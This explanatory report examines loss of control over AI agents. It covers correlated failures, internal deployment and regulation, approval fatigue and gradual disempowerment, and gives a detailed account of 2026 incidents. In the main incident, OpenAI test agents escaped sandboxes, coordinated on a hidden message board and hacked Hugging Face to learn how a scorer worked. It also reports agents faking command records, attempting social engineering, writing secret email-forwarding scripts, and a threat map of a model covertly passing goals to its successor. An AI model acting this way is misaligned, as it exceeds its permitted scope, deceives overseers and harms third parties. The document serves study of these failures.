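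Another objection is that deployment settings can't remove a bad tendency that a model learned in training. If the model tends to hide its mistakes, taking away its administrator password doesn't change that tendency, and the next customer may give the same model much wider permissions.

Stix and colleagues reply that a deployer can change settings today, without waiting for researchers to understand models' propensities better. They present their approach as an addition to research on the models, and the reply is convincing on those terms, since the shop can move its backups without a theory of misalignment.

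But restrictions can also make an agent seem safer than it is. A year of good behaviour from an agent that could do little harm is weak evidence of how it would behave with full access, since it may never have been in a situation where a harmful tendency would show. If a company removes the restrictions because of that record, it could be testing the agent properly for the first time on its most important systems.

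### What happens over many runs

A 0.1% chance of harm sounds small, but companies run popular agents far more than once. The chance that a single run goes well is 99.9%, so if runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 runs all go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. This gives:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each run of an AI system independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000, and above 99.99% over 10,000. Keeping that chance below 1% over a million runs would require a rate below about one in 100 million per run, and no practical amount of testing before deployment could confirm a rate that low.

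The number of runs is a deployment choice. A company can go from 100 runs to 10,000 in a day by opening the product to more customers, without changing the model or its permissions.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, like coin tosses, which is doubtful when every run uses the same weights. A misleading memo might fool some of a thousand human employees and not others, because they have different habits and blind spots, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to misread it in much the same way. The copies don't always respond identically, because their tasks differ and developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers, but they all share any flaw in the weights.

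Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's model has a flaw that makes 1% of runs go wrong, and that without the flaw none do. The average risk per run is 0.1%, but the chance of at least one harmful run in 1,000 is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't have the flaw. If it does, however, the company should expect about ten harmful runs in those 1,000, and the first would show that the true rate was ten times the average.

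An even worse problem may be that the copies fail at the same time. If the flaw appears only when agents read a particular error message, and a popular supplier starts sending that message one afternoon, all 1,000 copies could go wrong within the hour. People can usually contain one misbehaving agent and then pause the others, but 1,000 at once might overwhelm them. Counting only the chance of at least one failure would miss this danger and make the arrangement look safer than independent runs, since most days would pass without trouble.

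Shared weights can also weaken monitoring. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, both may miss the same things.

A company can catch some flaws by starting with a small trial. If a flaw leads to harmful behavior in 1% of runs, a trial of 300 independent runs in a harmless setting has about a 95% chance of revealing it. A trial wouldn't reveal a flaw that appears only in response to something found in the real setting, such as an administrator password. The company would have to guard against those flaws by giving each agent separate credentials and having a way to stop all the agents at once.

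Stix and colleagues argue that once advanced systems have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". The comparison fits independent runs, but deployments that share the same model weights would tend to have the same outcome, so a failure in one would be likely to occur in the others.

### Use inside AI companies

Some of the riskiest deployments are inside AI companies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, so the systems may be doing real work before anyone outside the company has tested them.

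Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how a company's internal use of a model differs from selling it as a product. Customers typically get a model that has filters and is trained to refuse harmful requests, and they reach it through a channel that the company limits and logs. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with any request. The company may also let a model read its private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Some staff can rewrite the instructions that govern how the model behaves.

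All three features of the deployment environment therefore make loss of control more likely. Access and permissions are broad, and criticality is high because the model may be working on the systems meant to keep later models under control. An agent inside the company that trained its model might be able to reach that model's weights, which the furniture shop's agent couldn't.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that the work a model does matters more than whether outsiders can also use it. Kwon and Casper count a deployment as internal only if the system is available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also include models sold to the public if the developer uses them for AI research, training data, safety tests or core infrastructure. Their definition seems better for judging the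 risk of losing control, because a model keeps its internal permissions when it goes on sale.

In the case that worries researchers most, a company uses one model to help build the next. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out routes by which this could end in loss of control. In outline, it might happen like this:

1. A company gives a capable model a large part in its AI research.
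2. The model has a goal that conflicts with the company's, and a tendency to act on it covertly. The company's tests don't detect this.
3. While preparing training data or code for its successor, the model passes the goal on.
4. The successor is more capable, and the company gives it more of the research.

Charnock and colleagues point out that the model might also tamper with safety research or leave weaknesses in the company's code that it could exploit later. Apollo Research assumes that the model is misaligned and inclined to scheme, so the map shows how things might go wrong but not how likely that is. The second step is the most disputed, and the experiments described earlier don't settle it.

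The first step is much less doubtful. Charnock and colleagues collect statements from the companies. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. That is the company's own figure, and productivity is hard to measure. But even if the true multiple were half that, a company that locked down its internal agents would give up a large advantage.

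Outsiders seldom get to check the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe one exception, in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing its agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic deserves credit for letting him try, but if one person could find several in three weeks, there are probably more, both at Anthropic and at companies that haven't invited anyone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) concludes that external auditors' checks still largely leave out the risks of using models internally before release.

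The law has begun to cover developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Kwon and Casper say they must do this confidentially every quarter. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

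Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in these duties. A developer must review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. The state receives summaries, not the underlying test results, and has no independent way to verify them. Each developer also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require a new disclosure. A company could assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model might be able to do far more, even though no single change seemed big enough to report.

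New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and leaves the same word undefined, but it also requires large developers to register and gives them 72 hours to report most serious incidents. Kwon and Casper think the European rules probably cover a company's internal use of its own system, but the detailed reports on a model's abilities are due only when the company puts the model on the market. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the government demand code and weights, but its main penalty applies only when a system leaves the company.

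Kwon and Casper note that government inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and have immediate access to monitoring data. By contrast, an AI regulator depends mostly on what companies choose to tell it, and may not know that a particular internal model exists.

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of their safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that came across them, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted auditors. They propose that companies disclose, among other things, how long their agents usually run without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An outsider could learn more about the risk of losing control from those two figures than from most descriptions of a company's safety culture.

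### When someone releases an autonomous system on purpose

The advice so far assumes a deployer who wants to stay in control. Some people don't, or are willing to gamble with it.

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free harness that normally asked the user to approve each step, but the user switched to a "continuous" mode that skipped the approvals. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons and posted a few threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

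ChaosGPT failed because the models of the time were poor at long tasks and because it had very little access. It tried to cause harm because its instructions told it to, so better alignment in the usual sense would have helped only if the model had refused the job. With a far more capable model, the remaining barriers would be those other people had set up, such as a bank's identity checks or a cloud company's rule against unverified customers. The developer could also close the user's account, unless the user was running a downloaded open-weight model.

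An employee could do something similar from inside an AI company. Kwon and Casper point out that someone with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through careless instructions. That person would already have access that an outsider would have to steal, which is a reason to apply least privilege to staff as well as to agents.

Whoever releases a system that can copy itself may lose control of it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. To stop administrators from blocking it with a false report that a machine was already infected, he had it ignore such reports one time in seven. This rate was far too high, and copies accumulated until thousands of machines slowed drastically. Morris had no way to recall them. The program had no intelligence,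 and it entered those machines without authorisation, by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords.

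## Can control be lost when every system works as intended?

In some accidents, every part does what its designers specified, and the harm comes from how the parts affect one another. Changing one number could have slowed Robert Morris's worm, but these accidents have no such fix. People can also lose control without any accident, if they stop checking what their systems do or if those systems come to depend on them less.

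### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that combine two features. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear plant has both features, while a university is complex but not tightly coupled, so a cancelled lecture doesn't immediately disrupt other services. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the whole system, not because they happen often.

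The accidents Perrow describes still usually begin with small failures, such as a stuck valve, that combine in an unexpected way. Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis an earlier section described, argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the spacecraft's legs swung out as planned, and the jolt briefly triggered the sensors that detect the ground. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs and sensors behaved normally, and the software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal.

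The requirements seem to have been defective, since the design of the whole can be bad even when every part works. Testing each part against its own specification would have found nothing wrong, so the search for the origin has to include the overall design. Barrett and colleagues point out that each AI system might likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. When the systems belong to different companies, it may be nobody's job to design the whole.

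Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is probably too strong. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found that they ran for years with few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, backup checks and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. Those practices depend on people who understand the work and have time to intervene.

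### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. American regulators published a detailed reconstruction that September. In outline:

1. At 2.32 pm, in an already nervous market, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a major share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
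2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These programs hold only small positions, so they soon began selling too.
3. The programs passed contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but on balance bought only about 200.
4. All this trading raised the volume figure that the first program followed, so it sold faster. The contract lost more than 5% in under five minutes.
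5. At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract began to recover.
6. Many firms' programs for trading individual shares had meanwhile paused, as their designers intended when prices moved sharply. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. Most were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

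No program in this sequence had to malfunction, and even the sensible decision to pause made matters worse when many firms did it at once. But the case is an imperfect example, because selling without a price limit was a questionable choice and a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, had also been placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. Experts still disagree about how much he and the large seller each contributed.

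The crash shows that speed and feedback between programs can defeat human supervision even when no program has a harmful goal. It doesn't show that such events grow into loss of control. This control failure ended quickly because an exchange could halt trading and cancel the resulting trades. AI agents spread across several companies may have no central body with similar powers.

The trading programs also followed fairly simple rules. An AI agent might notice that a share price of one cent is absurd and stop trading, but its response is harder to predict than that of a program with fixed rules. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so using agents from different developers may help less than hoped.

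### Approving without checking

A person who has to approve each step could break a chain of events like this if they pay attention. The best recent measurements concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), puts the figure at 97%.

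A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped checking. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. To measure how closely reviewers are checking, someone has to mix in requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test, according to the software blog Hyrax. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people do seem to read what they're approving when they have one substantial decision to make. A company that wants real human oversight might therefore do better to ask for fewer approvals.

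These figures should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic used them to justify handing most approvals to its classifier, and because testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at stake. Even so, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain except by declining attention.

On these numbers, the classifier makes users safer, although it let 116 dangerous commands through. It also means people see fewer of the agent's actions. Passive loss of control could consist of many steps like this, each an improvement on relying on tired human reviewers.

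People can delegate more to an AI agent and still supervise it. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions and that the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes this increase as small. Watching for trouble and stepping in may be better supervision than approving each action.

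Supervision works only while the supervisor can recognise trouble. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their clinics introduced AI support. In a separate experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An employer can restore effort fairly quickly by improving working conditions, but recovering lost skill could take many years if a generation of specialists never learns to do the work unaided.

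### Why firms loosen oversight together

An employer could slow its agents down to give reviewers more time, but it would get less work done. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the true effect could be smaller because keen programmers may be more likely to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that firms that keep strict human oversight will tend to lose out to firms that don't.

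An invented example shows how this can trap everyone. Suppose two firms share a market worth £20 million in annual profit. If they supervise their AI agents equally closely, each earns £10 million. If only one loosens oversight, it works faster and takes £15 million, leaving £5 million for its rival. Loose oversight also causes accidents that damage trust in the whole industry, so each firm that loosens it costs both firms an expected £2 million.

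| | B keeps strict oversight | B loosens oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict oversight** | A: £10m, B: £10m | A: £3m, B: £13m |
| **A loosens oversight** | A: £13m, B: £3m | A: £6m, B: £6m |

If B is strict, A earns £13 million by loosening and £10 million by staying strict. If B is loose, A earns £6 million by loosening and £3 million by staying strict. Whatever B does, A earns £3 million more by loosening, and the same is true for B. So both loosen and earn £6 million each, although each would earn £10 million if both stayed strict.

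The result depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose a court made each careless firm pay the full £6 million cost of its own accidents, with no effect on its rival. Loosening would then gain a firm £5 million in sales and cost it £6 million, so both would stay strict. Real firms also compete year after year, which makes agreements easier to keep, and some customers will pay more for reliability. But liability may be hard to apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that it is unclear whether existing law is adequate, because harm is difficult to trace and several companies usually share responsibility for a system.

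Governments face a similar choice when they compete, and a war makes delay more expensive. In August 2026, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, considered how smaller conflicts, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between minor powers, could contribute to loss of control. Their argument has three parts:

- Armies under pressure may deploy AI systems before anyone has tested them properly.
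- A government that has lost officials and officers to a long war may let AI systems fill their roles, with more access and less supervision.
- Trouble may be harder to notice and to trace to a particular system, and there may be nobody with the authority or physical access to shut it down.

The first two parts mainly concern systems that already have bad goals. The third also covers failures that arise only from interactions between systems, and these failures more closely resemble the flash crash.

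Kempkey and colleagues call this analysis the most speculative part of their work and decline to put numbers on it. They also give reasons why the effect might be the opposite. Commanders may distrust an unpredictable weapon because a mistake could lose the war, and satellite images and AI monitoring could make conflict zones easier to observe. The analysis also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain very capable systems. Still, the paper is useful because most work on AI and war considers only the great powers.

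### What if society no longer needs people?

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument about competition to whole societies. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems have always needed people to function.

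Firms need workers, and workers use their wages to buy what firms make. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. If AI does most of the work, less money will reach households by default, and firms will have less reason to produce what households want.

Culture depends on people to carry it, so a belief that ruins its holders tends to die out with them. This has limited how harmful beliefs can become, but the limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch.

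States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated police would remove that check, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

People also can't count on one of these systems to correct another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens are better off, but they now depend on the state for money and it no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit on lobbying for more automation.

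Kulveit and colleagues say people can gradually lose control even while every AI system successfully pursues the goals its operators gave it. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but have little say over what happens. In the severe one, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that control may be lost even without competition. In its theoretical model, a single AI system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could still treat human vetoes as something to minimize. The system's best strategy might be to leave people with formal authority that no longer has any effect.

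### Would people keep ownership, votes and the power to regulate?

Critics argue that people who own the companies and the machines could live comfortably off the returns, as retired people do without working. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin replies that owners who produce nothing and decide nothing might not keep their property for ever. The guest compares them to kings who once held absolute power and became figureheads, but adds that this is "not a foregone conclusion". The comparison with retirement is also weaker than it looks, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves and so have reason to protect pensions.

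Votes are another source of power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, however, that voting rights and official titles can survive while real power moves elsewhere. It says that each time a decision bypasses people, their institutions get less practice in making such decisions, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI.

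Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can live off oil revenue and need their citizens' taxes less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for taxing AI early, while governments still have a reason to do it. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudi citizens live well but can't vote their rulers out, so they fit the milder outcome better. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so it tests only a small part of the argument.

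In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They may react before the technology arrives, as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore expects serious social conflict and sudden turns, not a smooth decline.

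Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance will be hard to sustain because the same incentives act on business, politics and culture at once. This doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a steady loss of control is less likely, but people could still lose control through conflict. For example, a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner.

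The speed is also unproven. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that studies of Denmark and the United States had found no link between AI and overall employment, while several other studies had found falling employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. So far this looks more like a change in who gets hired than an end to the need for human labour. But fewer junior jobs now could mean fewer experienced people later, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms may stop training people for work they expect to automate.

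Permanent loss of control is even harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone isn't enough, since people depend on power stations and still decide how to run them. By that standard, a country that could return its tax office to human staff within a few months has delegated a lot but kept control. But if a country's last trained inspectors retired 20 years ago and nobody else understands the tax rules, it may still have the legal right to take the work back but no practical way to do so.

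## What do the incidents of 2026 show about where control failed?

The control failures of 2026 took hours or days, and investigators could often read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The best-documented case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Training, software flaws and OpenAI's decisions all contributed, and people still disagree about which mattered most.

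### How the Hugging Face attack happened

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account for METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI tools to go through about 1,300 agent transcripts.

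The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from a shared package server. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

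The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the program through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

The trouble had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised against stopping the test because they saw no need.

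On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

This time OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board on the rebuilt server, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 eventually joined, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and sent the others hundreds of assignments.

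The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

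The agents turned to Hugging Face partly because records of earlier test runs there might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials already exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and they later downloaded four private code repositories.

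Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators' AI tools had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of its research systems and had gained administrator rights and read 956 stored secrets. Staff found the link to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, when credentials they had found matched the stolen ones. Agents had first reached the internet from the rebuilt server 12 days earlier.

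Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The clean-up still took Hugging Face's security team two weeks of full-time work, according to California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*.

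### What were the agents trying to do?

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or earlier records in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it selected the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

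These figures are rough because the categories overlap, the investigators had no time to check the results in detail, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. According to both reports, the agents were trying to get a good score, but what would have helped depends on what they were looking for. Keeping the answers out of reach might have stopped agents that were only looking for answers, but it would have done little to stop agents trying to find out how OpenAI checked their work.

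There is little sign that the agents set out to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

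A few agents held back. One refused to take part in what it described as malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). But no agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so.

Some agents that were running out of time also took risks for the others, trying experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. The fakes the investigators found were small tests meant for use against the automated scorer, and the agents' reasoning rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. The investigators may have missed more elaborate fakes.

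### Which layer did each step belong to?

| Step | Where it belongs | What is uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn to get round obstacles and to leave one another notes | Training | OpenAI's own review is the only direct evidence |
| Agents receive impossible tasks | Written software: faults in the test | Estimates of how many tasks were impossible |
| Agents find one another on the package server | Deployment: a shared server that didn't separate its users | Some would call this a software design flaw |
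| Agents reach the internet | Written software: unknown flaws in the server | Whether OpenAI should have relied on that server as a barrier |
| Tens of thousands of agents run, some for days | Hardware and deployment | How much the scale mattered |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Written software and exposed credentials | How much to blame training, since agents knew this was out of scope |
| Nobody stops them for days | Deployment: monitoring and incident response | Whether this was an understandable mistake or negligence |

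The case for blaming training comes mostly from OpenAI, which reviewed the reasoning its agents wrote during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the scoring program rewarded it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward.

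OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents became more serious during training, but not more common. OpenAI thinks the agents started sending them because of exercises that gave them an approved tool for working together. This fits the earlier account of how reward hacking arises in training, but Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the training, so nobody outside the company has confirmed OpenAI's account.

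There is also good evidence that deployment mattered. After the incident, OpenAI reran the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and harness from its products, and found that models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In another experiment, a second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

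OpenAI has an interest in these results because they suggest its customers are safe, and it calls some of the results preliminary. They also don't rule out training as a cause. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. Those seven might never have found one another, but it took only one agent to find the exposed credentials.

The impossible tasks also seem to have been an important condition. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Longer working time may explain part of this difference, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early.

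Nothing suggests that a hardware fault played a part. A random fault could hardly make hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes behave the same way. Plentiful chips did contribute to the incidents, because they let OpenAI run tens of thousands of agents at once and give some of them enough computing power to continue for days. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work.

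The package server failure is harder to classify. Agents needed security flaws to reach the internet through the server, and its maker could repair those. But they could leave each other messages there using just the ordinary permissions they needed to install software. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, the maker never designed the server to keep users from communicating. The mistake was to rely on it for that.

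The strongest disagreement is over the role of the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places the failure in monitoring and governance. California's complaint says that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July without extra monitoring, and that it monitored the written reasoning of models live when its employees were using them, but not when the models were in training.

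OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It says that in hindsight it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If the origin is the point where someone could most easily have prevented the attack, 27 June and 5 July are the best candidates. On both dates staff had evidence that agents were attacking the company's own systems, and they could have kept the tests off until they understood why.

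### Other cases from tests and training

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from tests in which someone had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. According to Hindustan Times, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

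These look much more like configuration failures than the Hugging Face attack does. If the tests had stayed offline, none of the four models could have harmed an outsider. Opus 4.7 may simply have carried out its assigned task against the wrong company. But the models responded differently to the mistake. One backed off and another tried to abort, so a model's training may affect how much harm a wrong setting does.

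In August the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to use social engineering to get results. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 recorded actions and GPT-5.6 Sol two, though this doesn't show which model is more prone to social engineering unless both had similar numbers of chances. The attempts point to a weakness in sandboxes, because an agent may not need to break out if it can persuade someone outside to help it.

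OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, after it had tightened its security. According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK reports, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people stepped in.

In its August report, OpenAI said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the complaint is right, OpenAI took at least four times that long to respond. Monitoring had improved since July, but the alarm couldn't end the run. That limitation was as much a deployment decision as a software problem. Clubic reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training five days later and that, according to the complaint, the pause ended on 1 October.

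On 18 November, OpenAI described an incident from a training run on 17 October, and KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) recounts what happened. An agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. To save space, it replaced the conversation so far with a summary, a routine step called compaction. The summary was accurate, but the agent then started looking for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed in its reasoning that a colleague had rebuilt the environment. It then wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

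The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". Training intended to protect users from hidden instructions may therefore have taught the model something harmful.

One guess is that such training shows a model many examples of attacks, often ones that involve secretly forwarding email. After compaction, the model may have continued as if it were in one of those examples. If so, training made the model prone to this behavior and compaction triggered it. An engineer who inspected the compaction software would then have found it working properly.

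### Cases in ordinary use

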